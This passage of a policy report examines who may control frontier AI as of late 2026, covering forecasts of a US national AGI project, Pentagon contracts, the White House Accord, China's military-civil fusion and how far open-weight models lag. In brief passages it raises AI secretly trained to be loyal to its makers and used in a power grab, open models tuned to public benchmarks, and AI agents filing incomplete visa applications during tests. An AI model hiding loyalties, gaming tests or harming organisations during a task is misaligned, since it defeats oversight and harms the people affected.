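So the third premise is plausible for theft by the most capable states, but it supports state help more directly than state control. Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) points out that the American government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them as a condition of doing business. Combining the companies would leave fewer security systems to defend, but it would also create a more tempting target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate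 companies together.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner concluded that security alone would require a government project, and he expected one to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that the leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

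His deadline has not passed. By the end of November 2026, the government had intervened more forcefully than many expected in 2024. Its June order to Anthropic targeted foreign nationals, which fits his emphasis on espionage. In October, President Trump named the head of a new Super Intelligence Force.

The rest of the forecast looks further from coming true. The leading developers have not merged, and customers and private investors still pay for most of their chips. The Pentagon has also excluded Anthropic from defence work, although a national project would need Anthropic's researchers.

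Aschenbrenner gave an earlier deadline for espionage. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him predicting that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. Harris and Harris thought it safest to assume that this had already happened by April 2025. Aschenbrenner considered the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories a likely trigger for the project, but no such discovery has yet led to one.

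Aschenbrenner's forecast is hard to test because he left the form of the project open. He wrote that it need not involve literal nationalisation, and that developers might work with the Pentagon as the aircraft makers Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Readers have interpreted this very differently. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes the proposal as the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* treats Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, as a step towards it, though Stargate is a private venture. If large defence contracts are enough, the forecast could come true while companies still own the models and decide how to train them. Whether laboratories are merged under government command would be a much better test.

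China offers an example of state control without ownership. Harris and Harris cite press reports that the AI company DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports because they knew things that might be state secrets. Investors who wanted to approach the company reportedly had to go through a provincial Communist Party committee first.

### Designs for a national project

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse). Hastings-Woodhouse uses the term AGI for AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas of thought.

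She designed safeguards for such a project without taking a position on whether it should exist. In her scenario, the American government takes direct control of AGI development, perhaps using Cold War-era emergency powers over industry. A board of technical experts would have to approve the training of new models and any expansion of what existing ones may do. Congress would make the board's decisions binding on project leaders.

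The board would depend on early warnings from the people who work with the models. They would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set amount. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently the developer uses it. At the time, OpenAI's own safety rules called for new tests after each doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one.

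Her model for emergencies was CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her proposal would also let technical staff trigger an emergency pause, and would give anyone who wanted to object anonymously a representative to argue their case.

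One team in the project would track rival states' progress and plan for events such as the theft of model weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted the project to be able to abandon the race if its researchers found that they could not make AGI safe. This is in tension with the commission's recommendation, because a programme whose stated purpose is to win a race would be hard to stop.

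Harris and Harris were more concerned with who would run the project and who would pay for it. They favoured putting the Department of Energy in charge because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the state could manage frontier research day to day. Officials would therefore supervise security and the chain of command while companies did most of the technical work. Private investors would keep a share of the profits from any model that was safe to sell, because the government could hardly afford to fund the project alone.

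They also wanted the United States to actively delay China's progress and to combine the project's protection with operations against foreign spies. They accepted that this could lead to escalation, but argued that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke sabotage too.

Barnett and Scher consider a race of this kind unacceptably dangerous. They rate both a US national project and the present light regulation as carrying a high risk that people lose control of AI. They think a national project would reduce misuse by criminals and terrorists compared with light regulation, but increase the danger of war and of lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are their own judgements, and both researchers favour an international halt to frontier development. They also doubt that light regulation can last, because they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military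 and economic importance.

### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that combining all Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good. They describe their analysis, written for Forethought, as a rough research note.

A single project would remove most of the competition between Western developers, which can lead them to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson thought this benefit might be small. Regulation could restrain separate companies too, and teams inside one project might still race each other. Competition also sometimes helps safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish research to appear responsible.

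The pressure to race China depends mainly on how far ahead the United States is. A country that leads by two years can pause for six months and stay ahead, which is impossible with a lead of one month. Combining all Western computing power in one project might lengthen the American lead and so make a pause easier. But bureaucracy could slow the project, and China might respond by combining its own developers or disrupting the supply of chips, for example by blockading Taiwan. American leaders would also find it politically harder to pause a project they had created to beat China. Hadshar and Davidson could not tell which effects would be larger.

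They were more worried about the concentration of power. If only one project had the most advanced AI, no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its abuses. The project would have no competitive reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker tools. It would also work more closely with the president than several companies could. This would make it easier for a small group to seize control of the state, perhaps with AI secretly trained to be loyal to its makers.

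A government could write rules against this, such as limiting the project's activities or requiring it to let many companies sell versions of its models. But the government could change those rules, so they would be a weaker check than competition, which forces companies to sell good products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably hold a single project to such limits once it had great power.

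Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same concern. He thought the chief executive of a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, while elected governments at least have courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders. The American military could already seize power by force, but those institutions have prevented it from doing so for more than two centuries.

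But some of these protections work because a coup needs many people to cooperate. Aschenbrenner himself noted that AI would have replaced most of a company's staff by then, so a chief executive would not need their help. The same would be true of a government project. An officer's refusal to carry out an illegal order offers little protection if AI systems can carry it out instead. State control would therefore need new limits on who can give orders to the AI, and Aschenbrenner acknowledged that hardly anyone had worked on them.

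Hadshar and Davidson also denied that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but a market can support two if the revenue is more than double the cost of training. Competition law also discourages monopolies. They suggested that the government could make the leading developer sell the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, so that others would never fall too far behind. They expected the state to be heavily involved in any case, but thought defence contracts and partnerships could be enough for that.

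### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

Aschenbrenner said his main claim described what would happen, whether or not anyone liked it. He also used the forecast as a reason to act, writing that "if the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better". Forethought reports that this is a common argument for a single project. If enough officials accept it, they may start a project that would not otherwise have existed, and the forecast will then look correct.

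Some evidence suggests that the essay had this kind of influence. Harris and Harris credit it with bringing the idea of a national project into the mainstream, and the commission made its recommendation about five months later. But Harris and Harris also say people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years. One researcher at an AI company had privately urged them to recommend nationalisation almost a year before the essay appeared.

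Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in AGI. He says in a Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) profile that he had recently founded an investment firm focused on it. Such a firm benefits when investors believe AGI is near, but it is less clear that a government takeover would benefit the firm.

The same process could work between countries. A project of this size would use too much electricity to hide from China, which might speed up its own work in response. American officials could then point to the Chinese effort as proof that they had been right to race. Harris and Harris reply that China is already moving about as fast as it can. They cite a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, announced within days of Stargate. Governments rarely prepare plans of that size in a few days, so the timing suggests that China had decided to invest before it heard about Stargate.

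## The case that companies and the military will develop it together

Some observers go further than Hadshar and Davidson and regard the choice between company and state as false. A company can own a model while a military pays for some of the work, clears the company's staff to see secret material, briefs them on expected threats and exchanges employees with the company. Each side then has some influence over the model but not full control.

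### How soft nationalisation works

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in defence and intelligence, contains several instruments of soft nationalisation, or state control without ownership. President Trump issued it in June 2026 and presented it as a way to get better AI to the armed forces faster. He did not describe it as nationalisation of any kind.

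Some of the control comes from contract terms. Trump told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system that the forces depend on. A company bound by such a clause could not lawfully refuse service as Musk did with Starlink in 2022. However, it could still break the contract and shut the system down. To prevent that, the government would need its own copy of the model on computers that the company cannot reach.

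Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor, so a developer can lose both the military and the customers who build military software on its model. An agency may make an exception for up to a year, but its head must report it to two of the president's senior advisers.

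When the government helps a company with security, officials become involved in the company's daily work. Trump ordered defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to form partnerships with "willing" developers. Officials may share warnings about spies, help vet staff and protect data centres, and join security research that a company could not do alone. This helps protect a developer from the most capable foreign thieves, but it also gives the state some influence over whom the developer employs on sensitive work. Security clearances give the state more influence, because staff need one to see secret material and only the government can grant or withdraw it.

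Trump also asked for a plan for secure government computing sites, if Congress provides the money, and for a reserve of outside AI specialists who could help when needed. He told agencies to use special pay and hiring powers, which may make government salaries more competitive.

Officials may also examine a model before its release. On 4 August 2026, the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss a framework for such reviews, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The government did not plan to publish the details. Broadband Breakfast mentions voluntary testing by the National Security Agency (NSA) under an executive order of 2 June. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a military agency may see some models before customers do.

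Most of these instruments affect only companies that want government business or help. The June order also gives some support to the view that the state is mainly a buyer. It directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to build or customise their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It does not order any agency to train a frontier model.

### The 2025 awards and the classified networks

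In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering one question at a time. The Pentagon did not name the missions, but Albon noted that it had already expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection.

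Even the full $200 million would be little more than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so the contracts cannot have paid for much of the companies' training. They may have been worth more as a way into later military work. According to Biddle, the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools the department now uses on its classified networks, which are separate from the public internet.

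By May 2026 the department had agreed to put AI from eight companies on those networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DW had earlier reported all of them except Oracle, and noted that Anthropic was missing because of its dispute over restrictions on military use. The agreements allow "lawful operational use".

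The list is broader than the 2025 awards because it includes suppliers of chips and cloud computing as well as frontier developers, and also Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. The department therefore has several suppliers for many of the things it needs, which strengthens its position against any one of them. Classified work also makes it harder for a developer to see how the military uses its model, because it needs cleared staff and the department's permission to look.

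### What the contracts require

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle found that all four 2025 agreements include a provision for sharing information. The companies brief the department on how their best models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and they comment on the department's AI strategy. Google also agreed to brief it on adversaries' AI tactics. In return, the department may give the companies test data for military tasks and brief them on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for AI.

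The department can offer these briefings to "inform development / release of technologies", and it hoped the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This wording is the best evidence for joint development, because officers help to develop a company's next model if what they tell the company changes how it trains that model. The contracts allow for this but do not show whether it has happened.

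Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies also agreed to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. The companies would forecast the dangers of coming models so that the department would not be surprised. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that this is a conflict of interest. She says developers have offered little evidence for their forecasts and tended to emphasise risks that benefit them, such as an arms race. She would rather rely on independent assessors.

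The closest cooperation is in an amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February 2026, in which OpenAI agreed to place engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its system. The engineers may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but their contracts for classified networks, which The Intercept had not yet received, may include one.

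In two other documents, OpenAI was asked to make its model refuse fewer military requests. The department and OpenAI said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the companies are far more closely integrated into the department's AI development than people had understood. She said engineers work in lockstep with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts support her claim of close integration but are less clear about the systems themselves, because the government withheld descriptions of the products it added later, and OpenAI says its agreement forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

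People also move between the two sides. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, has more than 15 years' experience in defence policy and was most recently deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Bego (2026) points out in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a Chatham House paper, that several executives have gone the other way, joining the US Army to gain military experience and bring it technical knowledge. Such moves give each side people who understand the other, but these few cases don't show how common the moves are or whether they have changed any decision about a model.

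### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In autumn 2026 the American government also reached an agreement with the AI industry and set up a task force to oversee its AI policy. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. An executive order that day told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name does not mean that the Accord covers only AI far beyond human ability.

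Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of checks in the one-page text:

- The company monitors what its models can do and prevents them from hacking into other systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the findings and oversees the controls.

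The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though its measures could later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify one method of testing. Two companies could therefore both comply after very different checks.

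Whether a company signed did not depend on its military work. Anthropic signed after the Pentagon had excluded it. Microsoft supplies the classified networks, but its chief executive attended the meeting without signing.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times reports that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and that David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a member, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie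 Wiles.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. Within 120 days, by around 12 February 2027, it must report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. At its first meeting it commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

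Michael will also build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. He already helps run the Pentagon's AI purchases, so he would learn about failures at companies his department buys from. That could make the department a better-informed customer, but it could also discourage companies from reporting everything if they think they might lose a contract.

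The Force has no known power to punish a company. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the released material that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. The Force may consider whether the law should require developers to report incidents. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the initiative for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

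The Force's first case concerned Anthropic, whose AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said on 17 October that officials had immediately told the company to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and stop it happening again. He wanted the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat". A company that hopes for contracts or fears harsher rules has good reason to follow such an instruction, even if no law requires it to. But the Force has not yet shown what it would do if a company refused.

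### Defence money and mutual dependence

Silicon Valley and the military have long had close ties. Bego recounts that early Silicon Valley companies grew through defence contracts, and that semiconductors and GPS came out of government-funded work. After the Cold War, defence spending fell and commercial companies took the lead in new technology. In 2018, employee protests led Google to limit its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to speed up its use of AI. By 2026, several large technology companies were openly taking part.

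Bego cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. By some estimates, American and European defence start-ups raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. These figures cover far more than frontier AI, including cloud services and drones. They show that the military market for technology is growing, but they don't measure how much the military contributes to the most powerful models.

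Bego is most concerned about companies and governments needing each other. A government that regards a company as vital to national security may loosen regulation for it, or rescue it if investors lose confidence. The company then depends more on public money and finds it harder to refuse the government's requests. Bego thinks both could feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush harmful systems into use.

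Foreign customers may also stop trusting the company. Bego gives the example of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who reportedly lost access to his email and other cloud services in 2025 after Trump imposed sanctions on the court. If other governments expect an American company to follow American foreign policy, they have a reason to build their own systems or buy elsewhere.

Bego calls her conclusions "inevitably speculative", and her paper does not cover AGI or how useful military AI is in battle. The rescue she describes also looks less likely for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Anthropic's sales now cover more of its costs.

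### China

China has a formal policy, called military-civil fusion, for getting private companies to work with the military, while American officials rely on contracts and persuasion. The Chinese government expects companies to help modernise the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and make the country less dependent on foreign technology. Bego describes the state, including the military, as a major early customer that gives promising companies money and helps them grow. Several of the largest, such as Huawei, reportedly have roots in the PLA. Many companies have since become mainly commercial and need the government less as a customer, but they remain tied to the military.

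DeepSeek is the most relevant example for frontier AI. Bego, citing Reuters, writes that DeepSeek's models support some of the PLA's experiments with autonomous drones and are spreading through the Chinese military. This shows that the PLA uses the models, but not that it helped develop them. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the PLA may not have needed the company's help to use them.

Procurement records show more clearly who supplies the PLA. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University examined nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010 rather than the state's traditional arms makers. So private companies were already important to the PLA's use of AI. But the contracts predate the current generation of general-purpose models, and the PLA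 can buy equipment from a private company without having any influence over its research.

Chinese law gives the state more power over these companies than procurement does. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Company law also requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them. The reported travel limits on DeepSeek's staff suggest that officials can also act informally. A Chinese developer would therefore find it much harder than Anthropic to refuse a military request and then challenge the consequences in court.

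The Chinese state's legal power over companies does not show how it uses that power. Most of the public evidence is official policy, procurement notices and press reports, which reveal little about whether Chinese officers influence the training of a particular model. American officials often treat military-civil fusion as if it made every Chinese technology military, and Bego notes that military-civil fusion is a main justification for American export controls on AI chips. Treating all Chinese technology as military may be sensible when setting export controls, but it is weak evidence that companies and the military develop AI together.

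### Buying a product or developing it together

Much of the American evidence shows the Pentagon buying AI, which is different from helping to develop it, even if the supplier also provides training and technical support. The Pentagon buys models that companies also sell to civilians, and it replaced Claude with rival products when it disagreed with Anthropic. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon even has access to the data it would need to check the proprietary systems it buys. A full partner in their development would probably have that access.

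The comparison fits less well when a company uses secret data and its own engineers to adapt its model to military tasks. A few kinds of evidence would help distinguish a purchase from joint development.

| Evidence | Suggests a purchase | Suggests joint development | American record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The company finishes the model before the military adapts it | Military data or requests change how the company trains it | Contracts allow briefings to influence development, with no known result |
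| Money | The military pays for access and support | The military pays for much of the training | Awards of up to $200 million per company |
| Rights | The company can sell the improved model to anyone | The state owns or restricts versions made with its data | The published accounts of the contracts do not settle this |
| Release | The company decides when to release a model | Officials can delay or change it | Officials and companies discussed reviews before release, but kept the details private |

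On present evidence, companies and the Pentagon are jointly developing military applications of frontier models, while the companies develop the underlying models alone. That division may be hard to maintain. Company engineers who work at a military command will learn where a model fails, and the company can correct those faults in the next version it sells to everyone. Military needs could then influence the general model even if the Pentagon never pays for its training.

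## The case that neither can keep it to themselves

Companies and the Pentagon can share control of frontier AI only while nobody else has anything similar. Supporters of the fourth view expect others to catch up within months, and think being first will matter much less after that.

The argument is about fixed levels of ability. One company could stay ahead for ten years while dozens of other groups reached the level at which a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers. The number of groups at that level matters to the hospital, even if a government that wants military superiority cares most about who is ahead.

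### Publication, theft and falling cost

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives everyone the same model on the same day. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that a developer that releases weights can no longer monitor or ban users, and that anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

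A thief gets the leader's current model, possibly an unreleased one. But a state that steals weights has good reason to keep them secret, so a theft may add only one new holder, whereas publication can add thousands. Better security at the leading developer makes theft harder, but it cannot stop a rival from publishing a comparable model.

Rivals can also train an equivalent model themselves, later and for less money, helped by knowing that it can be done. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

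Grogan (2026) made a particularly bold version of this case in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that open models had already reached frontier performance, so expensive pre-training no longer gave anyone a lasting advantage. He also thought open weights suited governments, because no supplier can withdraw a model that a government runs on its own computers. A defence ministry with such a model would avoid the kind of negotiation over usage policy that the Pentagon had with Anthropic. If Grogan is right, the spread of AI weakens companies more than it weakens states.

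### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent day on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The gap between the two days averaged four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025.

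This rule is generous to open models. Epoch AI repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of them. If the open model must score higher outright, the gap grows to six months. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones.

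AISI found that the gap in cyber tasks had narrowed since 2025, but warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from this. Its results also don't predict whether open models will match the large advances that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Barry later measured a newer open model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. His figure suggests that the narrowing may have stopped, though he used a different measure.

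*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. It compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

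| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, many tests | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Open and closed models, many tests | 93 days, or 177 for the best American open model |
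| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

These figures contradict Grogan's claim that open models have reached the frontier. They support the weaker claim that abilities only closed models have today will probably be available in open ones within a year. Open models have also become good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

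### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Any given level of AI ability gets cheaper to reach, though the most advanced model may cost more each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly three each year, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3.

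Epoch AI's published scores and compute estimates allow a rough check of how fast training is becoming more efficient. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after the original GPT-4, scored higher with about a sixth of the training compute, which implies a gain of at least 2.8 times a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute, which would imply a yearly gain of more than a hundredfold. But the second comparison is a poor guide to the general trend, because the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative and Moonshot may train more efficiently than OpenAI.

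If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about 27 months to match the leader's present model through better algorithms alone. Open developers have been catching up in about four to six months, so they must have had other help, such as more chips of their own, methods copied from the leaders or distillation. Some of the apparent speed may also come from tests that overstate how capable their models are.

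Distillation saves compute because the student model does not have to learn everything from scratch. Epoch AI estimates from patchy evidence that it makes training several times more efficient. Distillation also needs little data by the standards of the field. Developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

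Larger student models do better. On AIME, a mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Students may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. Reasoning is particularly hard to copy in full, because a model usually needs a lot of its own trial and error to learn it. Epoch AI therefore doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it probably closes much of the gap.

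Running a model has become cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that both solved every time.

### A thousand teams in one year

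Turchin and Denkenberger made a simple estimate of how long the first team to build a superintelligent AI would have before a second team succeeded. They imagined 1,000 teams succeeding at random times within one year, and gave the median time between the first and second as around eight hours.

If *n* teams succeed at random times during a period *T*, the average gap between the first two is *T*/(*n* + 1). For 1,000 teams and a year of 8,760 hours, that is 8.75 hours. The median gap is *T* × (1 − 0.5^(1/*n*)), or about 6.1 hours, which is lower because a few long gaps raise the average. Their figure is closer to the average than to the median, but either way the leader would be less than half a day ahead.

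The measured lag of open models is more than 300 times as long as the calculated gap. One reason for the difference is that the calculation assumes far too many serious competitors. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that most of the 1,000 or so AI teams work on narrow AI, meaning systems for a single kind of task. If only five teams were spread at random over the year, the average gap would be two months.

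The assumption of an even spread matters just as much. Teams differ greatly in money, compute and skill, so most would probably finish around the middle of the period, with only a few far ahead. If the 1,000 dates follow a bell curve, with 95% inside the same one-year window, the first team leads the second by about 26 days on average. Teams also read the same research and hire each other's staff, which brings their dates closer together, and a team that hears of a rival's success may start before it is ready.

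The question here is about the first two teams, and the leading closed developers are much closer to each other than open models are to them. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, 5 February 2026, and scored less than a point apart on Epoch AI's index. Companies choose release dates partly with rivals in mind, so this does not prove that they finished within hours of each other. But it suggests that a leading company may have an equal long before the public has an open model as good.

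### Why a short lead may be enough

Weights are of limited use without chips to run them. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If both countries used all those chips to run the same model, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. This is a strong reply where the rival is another state, because a war or a research programme could use millions of copies. It is much weaker where the concern is criminals, who may need only a few.

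Chinese developers have partly made up for their chip shortage by renting chips in other Asian countries. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the American government has tightened its rules on such rentals and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Anthropic has also strengthened its defences against distillation. The article gives an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. Raschka's figure of 93 days does not show such growth yet, but a model published in November may have finished training before the new rules took effect.

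A lead of a few months could also decide the outcome if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a new model makes its developer's research five times as fast, and a rival obtains an equal model four months later. By then the leader will have made as much progress as it would have made in 20 months at the old rate. The rival's research then speeds up as well, so the rival may stay four months behind while the difference in ability becomes much larger.

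How long such a lead would last depends on how hard further improvement becomes. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, Bostrom expected improvement to get easier and the gap to grow, while Yampolskiy argued that progress may slow, letting followers draw closer. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years.

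Developers can lengthen their lead by restricting access to new models, since rivals can't distil a model without its answers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open model could also build complete cyberattacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But Z.ai was also worried enough to delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

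How far AI spreads through publication also depends on whether companies are willing to publish their models. Meta once championed open models but released its later Muse Spark only as a closed model, and Alibaba's newest flagship is also closed. Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek's success, and Amazon published the weights of a large model, Ergo, on 1 December.

### Evidence that would favour each side

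If open models stay within about six months of closed ones through 2027, despite tighter chip rules and defences against distillation, it will be hard to argue that anyone can keep frontier AI to themselves. The evidence would be even stronger if an open model matched a closed one that the open model's developers had never been able to use, and so could not have distilled, or if a state were proven to be running stolen weights at scale.

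A growing difference in test scores would favour the companies and states at the frontier, even if the lag in months stayed the same, because it would suggest that they were progressing faster. They would also gain if Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped publishing their best models. The leading companies' unreleased models could matter more than either of these changes. All the measured lags start from the day a closed model became public, so if a company has been using a much better model internally for a year, its real lead is a year longer than measured.

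## What it costs to build the most powerful AI, and who can pay

A developer can stay ahead of open models only by training better models, so the number of organisations at the frontier depends on how much that training costs. Published figures range from hundreds of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, mostly because they measure different things.

### One training run, one data centre, one year

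A single training run is the smallest of the costs of building the most powerful AI. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to estimate that the most expensive run known by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. The estimate includes only part of the hardware's cost, in proportion to how much of its working life the run used. A developer that already has a data centre, or can rent one, pays roughly this amount, but anyone else has to build one first.

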